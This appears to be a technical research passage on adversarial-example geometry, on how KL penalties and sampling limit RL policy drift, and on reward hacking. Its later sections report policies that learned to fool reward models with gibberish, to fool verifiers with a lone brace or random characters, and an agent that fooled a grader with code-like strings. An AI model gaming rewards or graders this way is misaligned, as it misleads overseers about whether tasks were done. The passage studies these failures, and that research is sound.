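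This result is compatible with the bound. For errors to stay at a fixed distance, the bound requires the error rate to shrink exponentially with the dimension, and the share of points on which Garg and colleagues' method can fail shrinks that fast. Their guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0375, about a fifth of the average distance at which Gilmer and colleagues' search found errors. It proves that the new classifier's robustness need not decline as dimensions are added, but not that the classifier is more robust than the network in 500 dimensions.

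The implications of the spheres for real images are less clear. Gilmer and colleagues investigated them on the handwritten digits of MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors containing the 1% of digits furthest along the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate (0.7%), the average distance to an error was only 1.3, and for an adversarially trained network with 1.4% error it was an estimated 5 or so. The ordinary network's error rate alone therefore did not force its errors to be so close. As *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it, results of this kind are a warning about geometry and do not prove that robustness on real images is impossible.

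In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked the assumptions behind a related family of theorems, which require each class to be spread fairly evenly through the space of images. They measured the volume of the smallest box that was aligned with the main directions of variation and held all their images of a class. This volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. At such small volumes, the theorem they examined gives a negative lower bound on the probability that an attack succeeds, so it guarantees nothing.

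In the networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained, attacks nevertheless needed a smaller average squared change per pixel at higher resolution. For one adversarially trained network, the change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate fell about thirtyfold between images of 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. But the number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the total squared change did not fall. The researchers leave open whether geometry or the design of the networks is responsible.

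### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

The spheres explain how errors on the manifold can lie close to the data. Errors off the manifold depend on how a network classifies the rest of the space, nearly all of which is static. Salvatore and colleagues studied this by considering every possible image that a network assigns to one class, such as cats, with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

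To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and the λs are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. The ratio equals D if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one.

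For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, the ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 95% accuracy. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500. Both are far above the 10 or 20 dimensions of a class of real images. The samples from the ordinary network look like noise to a person. The same happened with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. When Salvatore and colleagues replaced the description with a string of random letters, the set of matching images had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

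The sampling method may account for part of the 3,060. Each sample starts as noise, which varies in all directions, so if a tiny change is enough to turn noise into a "cat", the samples will still vary in nearly all directions. An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), reduces this concern by starting from a training image of another class and searching only within a random flat slice through image space. A random slice is likely to meet a region only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, just as a line and a plane usually meet in three dimensions but two lines usually do not. Slices with fewer than about 70 dimensions were enough to find every class, so each class region had more than 3,000 dimensions.

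### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to explain why such a large region would be close to every image. They replace the region with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that has d dimensions and a random position in the D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the image and the ellipsoid differ like two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend, and it is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

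The toy model explains the trend better than it explains the size of real attacks. In the simulations, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gained dimensions. A standard attack, which can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, has a squared length of at most about 3. The class regions of real networks must therefore be much closer to images than these ellipsoids are.

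Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions, and random images were further from them, with squared distances rising from almost zero to about 600. Distances from natural images also rose. Even in the most robust networks, each class region had around 250 dimensions, far more than real images have. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, such as horse and deer, a search that started from noise ended with a recognisable animal.

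These are correlations, and most robust networks are robust because of adversarial training, which could reduce the dimension and increase the distance without one causing the other. The sampling method also links the two measurements, since samples that barely move from their noisy starting points will have both a high dimension and a short distance. The trend depends on the kind of robustness measured. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions coped better with random noise and other common image corruptions. A low dimension is therefore not a general sign of a reliable network, though it may be necessary for resisting a search.

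### A boundary pressed against the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain off-manifold errors by how training shapes the decision boundary, the surface that separates one predicted class from another. They picture natural images as a flat sheet of paper floating in a box, with cats in some places and guacamole in others. In their model, training first pulls the boundary towards the sheet until it lies almost flat against it, rather than building vertical walls between the cats and the guacamole. Training then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below every cat and just above every guacamole.

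A cat image then needs only a tiny step down through the sheet to reach the guacamole side. The step looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to every direction in which real images differ, including the direction from cats to guacamole. In this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in two- and three-dimensional examples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first rounds of training and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, although it was already small at the start.

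Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks confined to an approximate image manifold with unrestricted ones. The confined attacks had to move 3.6 times as far on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. Attacks confined to off-manifold directions had to move only 1% to 3% further than unrestricted ones. This is good evidence that the closest errors are off the manifold, but weaker evidence for the dimples. If a classifier were equally sensitive to all directions, confining an attack to k of n dimensions would multiply the distance by about √(n/k), simply because fewer directions are available. With the dimensions they used, that gives factors of 7, 4.9 and 6.5. The measured factor is larger than this only on CIFAR-10.

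*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that training converges quickly in directions along the manifold and slowly in directions off it, and more slowly still when the data have fewer dimensions. Training can then stop with a boundary that separates the data accurately but is still badly placed everywhere else. The result is similar to the dimpled model, but here the off-manifold errors remain because learning is unfinished, whereas in the dimpled model training actively produces the boundary shape that causes them.

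### Which account covers which errors

Perceptual manifolds and dimples both explain errors off the data manifold, where training data put few constraints on the network. Salvatore and colleagues say their account is not limited to such errors. But their samples from ordinary networks are noise, so we can learn little from them about how often a network fails on images a camera could take.

The sphere argument explains on-manifold errors only if the manifold has many dimensions. In 20 dimensions, about as many as a class of real images has, the cap calculation for one error in a million gives a distance of roughly 1, the sphere's radius, so the bound hardly restricts where the errors can be. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors in typeface images where each letter could vary along only six dimensions, so those errors must have a more ordinary cause, such as too little training data.

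For text, it therefore matters whether fluent responses behave more like a 20-dimensional set or a 500-dimensional one, which none of these studies measured. Fluent responses are certainly numerous, since just two reasonable options at each of 200 points in a response would give about 10⁶⁰ of them. An error rate of one in a million would still leave about 10⁵⁴ errors. If the 200 choices were also independent, an average response would be within about 34 changed choices of an error, by an argument like the one for the spherical cap. Real word choices depend heavily on one another, so this only illustrates how the sphere result could carry over to text.

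The off-manifold accounts carry over even less directly, because text has no pixels that can be changed slightly. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that there are probably exponentially many gibberish sequences after which a language model would confidently predict any given token, but they did not test this. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, point out that a text, unlike an image, can be split into tokens in exponentially many ways, of which training uses only one. A model can respond differently to two of these versions even though they look identical to a reader. An input can therefore read as ordinary text and still be unlike anything in the training data.

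A policy can choose any response, so the distance to the nearest error also matters less than whether training can lead the policy to an error. A policy usually learns only from the scores of its own samples. It can therefore reach a one-in-10²⁰ error only if some responses it already samples score higher for being partway to that error, so that each round of training makes the next step more likely.

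## How far from the base model's text does a KL penalty let a policy go?

A KL penalty puts a price on rare responses, and the price follows from the training objective. For a given prompt, that objective is

E[r(y)] − β · E[log(π(y)/ρ(y))],

where π is the policy and ρ the base model. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(r(y)/β):

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

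where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief about which responses to give. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward model were perfect, so the penalty also preserves variety.

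In practical terms, π* is a reweighted base model. For any two responses a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A high enough score can therefore make an improbable response common. Responses with equal scores keep the proportions they had in the base model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives this property.

This matters when good and bad responses get the same score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies graders that accept some "hacks", meaning responses that pass the check without solving the task. It notes that a KL penalty holds the policy to the base model's own mix of accepted responses. In one experiment, training had moved the policy away from hacks. Raising β to 0.3 undid this and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Likewise, among responses that a learned reward model scores equally, π* produces exploitable errors and good responses in the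 same proportion as the base model does.

The penalty therefore controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that the region within a given KL distance does not match the region where the reward model is reliable.

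The distance depends strongly on β. If the base model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, π* scores s²/β higher on average than the base model, at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2 points for 2 nats. With β = 0.05, it is 20 points for 200 nats. A real reward model's scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve that far, but the calculation shows how loose a penalty with a small β can be. When β is small, the length of training may limit the distance more than the penalty does.

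### What rare responses cost

If a kind of response makes up a share p of the base model's samples, a policy that produces only this kind has the smallest KL divergence from the base model when it multiplies the probability of every such response by 1/p. Each log-ratio is then log(1/p), so the divergence is log(1/p) nats. Ten nats are enough to move entirely to a kind of response that the base model gives about once in 22,000 samples, and 20 nats are enough for one that it gives about once in 485 million.

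A policy that gives this kind of response only a share α of the time pays less:

α · log(α/p) + (1 − α) · log((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

The table shows the cost in nats.

| Share of the policy's responses | Base share: 1 in 1,000 | Base share: 1 in a million | Base share: 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

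A policy can raise the frequency of a kind of response from one in a million to 1% of outputs with a KL divergence of less than a tenth of a nat. A low KL divergence therefore does not rule out occasional unusual responses. This is also why Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worry about heavy-tailed errors, where a few responses with enormous scores could raise the average score while barely increasing the KL divergence.

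We can also calculate how much extra reward a rare kind of response needs to overcome the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.05 and that all other responses have the same score. For π* to give a response half the time when the base model gives that kind one time in a million, that kind must score 0.05 × 13.8, or about 0.69 points, higher than the rest. On the usual scale, a lead of 0.69 means that people are predicted to prefer the response about two times in three. So a fairly modest scoring error could make such responses half of the policy's output.

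Gibberish requires a far larger score advantage. If a fluent answer and a string of gibberish are both 200 tokens long, and the base model's log-probability for the gibberish is lower by an average of 6 nats per token, the total gap is 1,200 nats. At β = 0.05, the gibberish must score 60 points higher to become as likely as the fluent answer. The assumed gap is realistic, since the highest-scoring adversarial string that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340.

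The 60 points apply to one particular string, whereas the penalties in the table apply to a whole kind of response. Any single long answer, even a good one, is extremely improbable under the base model, but a policy can spread its probability over many wordings. If an exploitable error works in many wordings, their probabilities add up and adopting the error incurs only a small penalty, while an error that depends on an exact sequence of strange tokens incurs a large one.

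A limit on the reward also limits how far π* can go. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, π* can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most exp(1/β). In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried β from 0.05 to 1 with such a reward. The largest possible factor is about 485 million at β = 0.05 and 2.7 at β = 1. A learned reward model's score usually has no fixed maximum.

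### Best-of-n as a yardstick

To find the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the base model, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that the base model's responses are spread evenly over the ranks. The best of n then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, that is 5.9 nats. Earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when the base model is unlikely to give the same response twice among the n draws. If the base model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

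Best-of-n returns only samples from the base model, so each response is one that the base model could easily have given. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, and it moves much further from the base model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took best-of-n up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence for the same optimisation. Each training step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

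They warn against using KL to compare different methods, because a policy can change in ways that do not affect its score. A KL of ten nats after reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy gives only the best-scoring response in 22,000.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a larger reward model in place of human judges to score the policy. At a given KL divergence, the policy scored no higher with a penalty than without one. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

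### Total KL and KL per token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. The KL divergence between whole responses is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as Tang and Munos (2025) write in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Even a small average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for the policy to produce only a kind of response that the base model produces once in 485 million samples.

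The total KL limits how rare a kind of response the policy can favour, but the average KL per token is more relevant to whether the text still reads normally. At 0.02 nats per token, the base model gives the policy's tokens probabilities about 2% lower than the policy does, in geometric average. The gibberish above differed from fluent text by 6 nats per token, a factor of about 400 in per-token probability. A long response can therefore be very far from the base model in total and still be readable.

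The average KL per token can also be small when a few token probabilities change greatly. Suppose that one early word determines whether a response argues for or against a claim, and that the base model produces a response against it once in 1,000 times. A policy that always argues against the claim adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, which is only 0.007 nats per token in a 1,000-token response.

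Reinforcement learning often changes models in this way. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The next-token probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in a model trained with no KL penalty, and at over 98% in another trained with a more restrictive method. Where the probabilities did change, training mostly shifted them among tokens that were already plausible in the base model. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses recovered the gains in accuracy.

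The penalty's strength also depends on whether it uses the total KL or the average per token. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalytic materials, averages its KL estimate over the length of the response. If a developer does this without rescaling the reward, the penalty for each nat in a 200-token response becomes 200 times smaller. The gibberish would then need a lead of only 0.3 points instead of 60. Dividing the reward term by the length as well cancels this effect, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing how both terms are scaled.

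### The direction of the divergence

KL(π‖ρ) is an average over the policy's outputs. It is large if the policy often produces text that the base model almost never would, but it can be as low as 0.69 nats when the policy stops giving half of the base model's responses. The reverse divergence, KL(ρ‖π), is an average over the base model's outputs. It becomes infinite if the policy never gives one of the base model's responses, but it rises very little when the policy adds new ones. If a policy produces gibberish 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, KL(ρ‖π) is about 0.01 nats, however improbable the gibberish is under the base model.

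KL(π‖ρ) and KL(ρ‖π) can differ greatly for the same policy. For best-of-1,000 sampling, the upper bound on KL(π‖ρ) is 5.9 nats, while *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of 992 nats for KL(ρ‖π).

Training code can penalise the wrong one by accident. The usual method is to estimate the KL divergence from samples and let the software work out how to reduce the estimate. Tang and Munos show that, with one popular estimate, the resulting updates reduce KL(ρ‖π) instead of KL(π‖ρ). The best policy under that penalty is

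βρ(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula gives much weaker protection against gibberish. Suppose the base model almost always gives one fluent answer, β is 0.05, and a string of gibberish scores 0.1 points higher than that answer. Under this formula the gibberish gets half of the probability even if its base probability is practically zero, whereas under the intended penalty its share would stay practically zero. This calculation assumes that training finds the gibberish, and it treats a whole response as a single choice. Real code works token by token, which matches neither formula exactly.

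Shah and colleagues compared ways of implementing the penalty by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. One version's updates cancel out on average, and it sometimes made training unstable. Versions that correctly reduced KL(π‖ρ) produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

### What truncated sampling adds

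Many systems also restrict which tokens a model can sample. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable next tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities and draw from them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), for example, used top-5 sampling to collect responses for human comparison.

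At the start of training, when the policy equals the base model, a top-k cut is stricter than a KL penalty. It completely excludes the base model's less probable tokens, and no reward can bring them back while the cut stays the same. But the cut applies to each token separately, so a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1%, can pass a top-20 cut even though its total log-probability is about −1,380.

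The cut also changes as the policy is trained, because it uses the policy's own probabilities. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 4% and training raises this to 90%. With p = 0.9, the sampler can now pick only that token, and the base model's most likely token is excluded. As training continues, the sampler excludes whatever has become improbable under the policy, which may include ordinary text. A cut based on the base model's probabilities would keep excluding tokens that are improbable under the base model, but these samplers don't normally work that way.

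Truncation can even push a policy towards improbable tokens. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) studies training in which the sampler truncates the policy's distribution but the update uses the full distribution. When a response fails, the update lowers the probability of its tokens. Those tokens all come from the set that truncation keeps, so probability shifts to the excluded tokens, which training never penalises because they are never sampled.

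In runs where overlong answers counted as failures, a 2-billion-parameter policy made increasingly random choices. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. A variant with a correction to the scoring failed the same way, but later. With untruncated sampling, that variant reached 68% to 71% accuracy, and its choices never became more random than at the start.

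Developers can prevent this by applying the same truncation in the update. Wang and colleagues found this mismatch or a similar one, uncorrected, in seven of 55 training frameworks, reports and recipes that disclose how they sample. *Stale but Stable* (2026) avoids the problem by switching truncation off during training, so truncation does not help keep the policy's training samples close to ordinary text.

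### How far published runs go

Recent papers report KL values that look small, but it is often unclear how large the total divergence is. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used grade-school mathematics to train a language model that reuses its layers several times, and the KL divergence from the base model rose from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on harder problems, the divergence reached only 0.003 and the policy barely changed. If 0.084 is an average per token, a 200-token answer is about 17 nats from the base model, but if it is the total for an answer, the policy hardly moved.

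*ProFit* (2026) compared starting points for reinforcement learning on mathematics. When training started from a base model with no preparatory training, the KL divergence reached about 0.17, with responses of about 6,400 tokens. The divergence stayed below 0.05 from two better-prepared starting points. If 0.17 is a per-token average, the total over a response of that length is almost 1,100 nats.

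That run also shows that a low KL value does not guarantee fluent text. The average negative log-probability that the base model gives to the policy's text equals the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. In the run that reached 0.17, entropy rose above 6, and *ProFit* takes this to mean that the model was probably producing noise.

Some methods have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, left it out because such models can move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaced the learned reward model with a check of the final answer, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty.

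A policy can stay fairly close to its base model even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning with no KL term moved the model less than training on example answers did. They attribute this to the policy learning from its own samples, which mostly strengthens responses that already had a reasonable probability. Among many solutions with the same reward, it tends to find one near the base model.

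This tendency does not limit how far a policy can drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on checkable answers, its language can drift by any amount while the reward stays at its maximum. The paper suggests that drift occurs mainly when the task is new to the model, so that strengthening existing behaviour is not enough. The tendency to stay close to the base model also makes training more likely to find an exploitable error if that error is the nearest high-scoring response.

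## Do reward models give high scores to gibberish, and would a policy find it?

A KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish, but even without one, training would favor gibberish only if the reward model scored it above ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues found such gibberish for two leading reward models. But their method gave the policy a head start, so it remains unclear whether an ordinary policy would find it.

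### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues had a policy write a response, then used a fixed table to replace each token with another from the vocabulary, which turned readable text into gibberish. The reward model scored the gibberish, and reinforcement learning used that score to adjust the policy that had written the original. The training had no KL penalty and used no information about the reward model except its scores.

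They tried two tables. One shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other kept each token's number but looked it up in a different model's vocabulary, where the same number usually stands for a different piece of text. The policies trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then answered each of 100 new prompts eight times. The table below gives the average scores and the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

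| Text | Llama-based reward model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based reward model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Trained policy, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained policy, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. On average, it scored the shuffled gibberish 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers. On the usual scale, that gap corresponds to predicted odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

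Random tokens score low, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the high scores for gibberish. Only particular patterns score well, and it took training to find them. Before training, the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only 9 of 800 scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

Training could make progress from such a poor start because the algorithm compares eight responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The best of eight terrible responses therefore gets a positive score, and training makes it more likely.

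The scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish from the other-vocabulary policy at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated versions with the Llama-based model. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, but the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than +30, so a search limited to short strings would have missed this error.

### Starting from ordinary text

These results show that high-scoring gibberish exists and that scores alone are enough to find it. They don't show that a policy without the remapping would find it, because the remapping gives the reward model gibberish from the first step. An ordinary policy starts with fluent text, and most gibberish scores much lower than good fluent text. On the Llama-based model, random tokens score 21 points below GPT-5's answers, and untrained shuffled text scores almost 36 points below. A policy that began to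 garble its answers would probably lose points at first, and training would push it back towards fluent text.

A policy might be able to avoid this drop in score by adding a little nonsense at a time, since Bukharin and colleagues found that some responses with random text in the middle score highly. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy without the remapping, which would have tested this directly.

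Trained without a KL penalty, the policy in this experiment almost certainly stopped writing ordinary prose, which it had produced before training. The published gibberish repeats the same few fragments over and over. Because the shuffle replaces each token with exactly one other token, the policy's own text must have had the same repetition. Nothing in the reward favoured readable text from the policy, since the reward model scored only the remapped version.

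### What a nonsense string costs

An earlier search for high-scoring strings had much less success. Kwa and colleagues attacked Starling 7B-alpha, an older reward model, by repeatedly swapping tokens in a string, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. They searched strings of 133 tokens for 1,000 rounds. The best string scored 2.24, while responses from their base model, Llama 2-chat, averaged 0.33.

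The base model gave this string a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly −10 per token. Suppose a policy gives the string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence is then about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its average score rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019.

The paper reports a gain of 0.026, which would be correct if the base average were −0.33, so it may have left out a minus sign. With either figure, the string is a very poor way to raise the average score. A policy could use the same 13.35 nats to give only the best-scoring response in about 630,000, which would raise the average by more than 4.6 standard deviations if the base model's scores were normally distributed.

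A policy that always gave the string would gain 1.9 points but add 1,340 nats of KL divergence, so the gain would exceed the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.0014. As a rough comparison, if the gibberish of Zhang and colleagues also adds 10 nats per token, its 2,048 tokens would add about 20,000 nats. Its lead of 26.3 points over GPT-5's answers would then exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.0013. The newer reward model's error is far larger in points, but the string that triggers it is so long that it might gain no more points per nat.

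The actual penalty could be much lower, because language models give high probability to text that repeats what came before. If it averaged 1 nat per token before being multiplied by β, the reward for the gibberish would outweigh the penalty at any β below about 0.013. Some published training runs use a β of 0.001 or less, though its effect also depends on how the training code averages the penalty over tokens.

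Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher scores. Resisting a gradient search also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will resist a policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic graders used for reinforcement learning, lists a reward model that resisted gradient attacks but that a policy still learned to exploit during training.

### Policies that ended in nonsense

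Kwa and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy, with no remapping, whose outputs did become nonsense. They built the reward for this purpose by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to the score of a normal reward model. Training adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its responses consisted largely of "the", and the reward exceeded a billion.

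Every additional "the" earned more under this reward, so the score did not drop between ordinary text and nonsense. The run shows that a policy can move from fluent text to nonsense if the score rises along the way and the errors are large enough, but not that real reward models meet these conditions.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, report a case in which nobody had planted the error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with the KL coefficient set to zero. A rule-based program compared each final answer with the known solution, and a small language model, the verifier, rechecked the answers that the program rejected. The verifier wrote out its reasoning before judging each answer.

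Fine-tuning had made this verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while its true success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of meaningless characters as its final answer. Similar failures appeared after about 400 steps on another mathematics data set and after about 200 on science questions.

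Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly on wrong answers made of 1,000 random characters. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 10.6% of them. The same model before fine-tuning accepted 20.8%, yet the policy trained against that version never learned to exploit it. The share of gibberish that a verifier accepts is therefore a poor predictor of whether a policy will learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original verifier, but chance may also have mattered, since a policy has to produce an answer that fools the verifier before training can reinforce it.

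Nonsense was easier to reach in this case than in that of Zhang and colleagues, for two reasons. The verifier received only the extracted answer, so the policy did not have to garble a whole response. One random string in ten passed, so the policy did not need to find one exact pattern. Even with a KL penalty, the policy would therefore have been penalized much less for habitually answering with gibberish than for habitually producing any particular string.

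A different verifier, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, accepted almost none of the nonsense answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement at every step they report, up to step 550. A standard reward model also produces its score directly, so it may share some of this resistance. However, Zhang and colleagues' results show that scoring directly does not by itself protect a model from a directed search.

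*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, describes a milder case. The developers trained an agent using an early version of the tests' grader as the reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into its answers, which led the language model inside the grader to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this.

### What holds a policy close without a penalty

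Many systems that train models to reason leave out the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then depends only on the expected reward, not on the base model. Anything that still keeps the policy near ordinary text must come from the training process or the reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without a penalty stays close to its starting point, and they explain this mathematically for the case where rewards are either 0 or 1. Of all policies that always succeed, the closest to the base model is the one that samples from the base model and discards every failure. If the base model succeeds 10% of the time, this policy is only 2.3 nats away from it. They prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent.

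They then compared four training methods on science questions to find out what keeps the policy close to the base model. Two methods used the policy's own samples and two used outside data, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Policies trained on their own samples stayed closer to the base model at the same accuracy, whether or not they learned from wrong answers, so learning from wrong answers was not the cause. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, training on outside labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model's predictions did even better than reinforcement learning. The closeness therefore depends on which responses the training data favour.

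For gibberish, this is reassuring as long as the grader also accepts good answers. If the base model gives a million correct answers for every piece of gibberish that the grader accepts, the successful policy closest to the base model produces them in the same ratio.

But Huang and colleagues trained with a reward of this kind and no KL penalty, and the policy still ended up producing nonsense. In one example, it answered the sum 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 with a single brace. A 7-billion-parameter model can surely add these fractions, so the closest successful policy would almost always give the correct answer. The policy probably produced nonsense anyway because all prompts share one network, so a trick that earns reward on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

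A learned reward model is also less reassuring than a reward of 0 or 1, because its scores can take many values. If the highest-scoring response is gibberish, the best policy without a penalty always writes it. The policy can then stay near ordinary text only if training stops early or never finds the gibberish.

A simplified model shows how a policy moves away from its starting point during training. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η·r(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After k steps, the combined factor is exp(kη·r(y)), which gives exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(kη). Training without a penalty therefore resembles training with a strong penalty at first and a weak one later, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty works much like stopping early.

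Real training is more confined than this model because the policy learns only from its own samples. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 per step, and at that rate a string with log-probability −1,340 would never turn up unless earlier steps had made it far more likely. An update also changes the probabilities of unsampled responses, because they depend on the same weights, but it uses no information about their scores.

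Results without a penalty are mixed. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model without a penalty moved far from the base model and performed much worse than one trained with a penalty. After the reward model was fine-tuned to score more cautiously, the policy without a penalty did better than the one with it, even though it again moved far from the base model. Moving far from the base model therefore does harm only when the reward model makes serious errors on the outputs the policy reaches.

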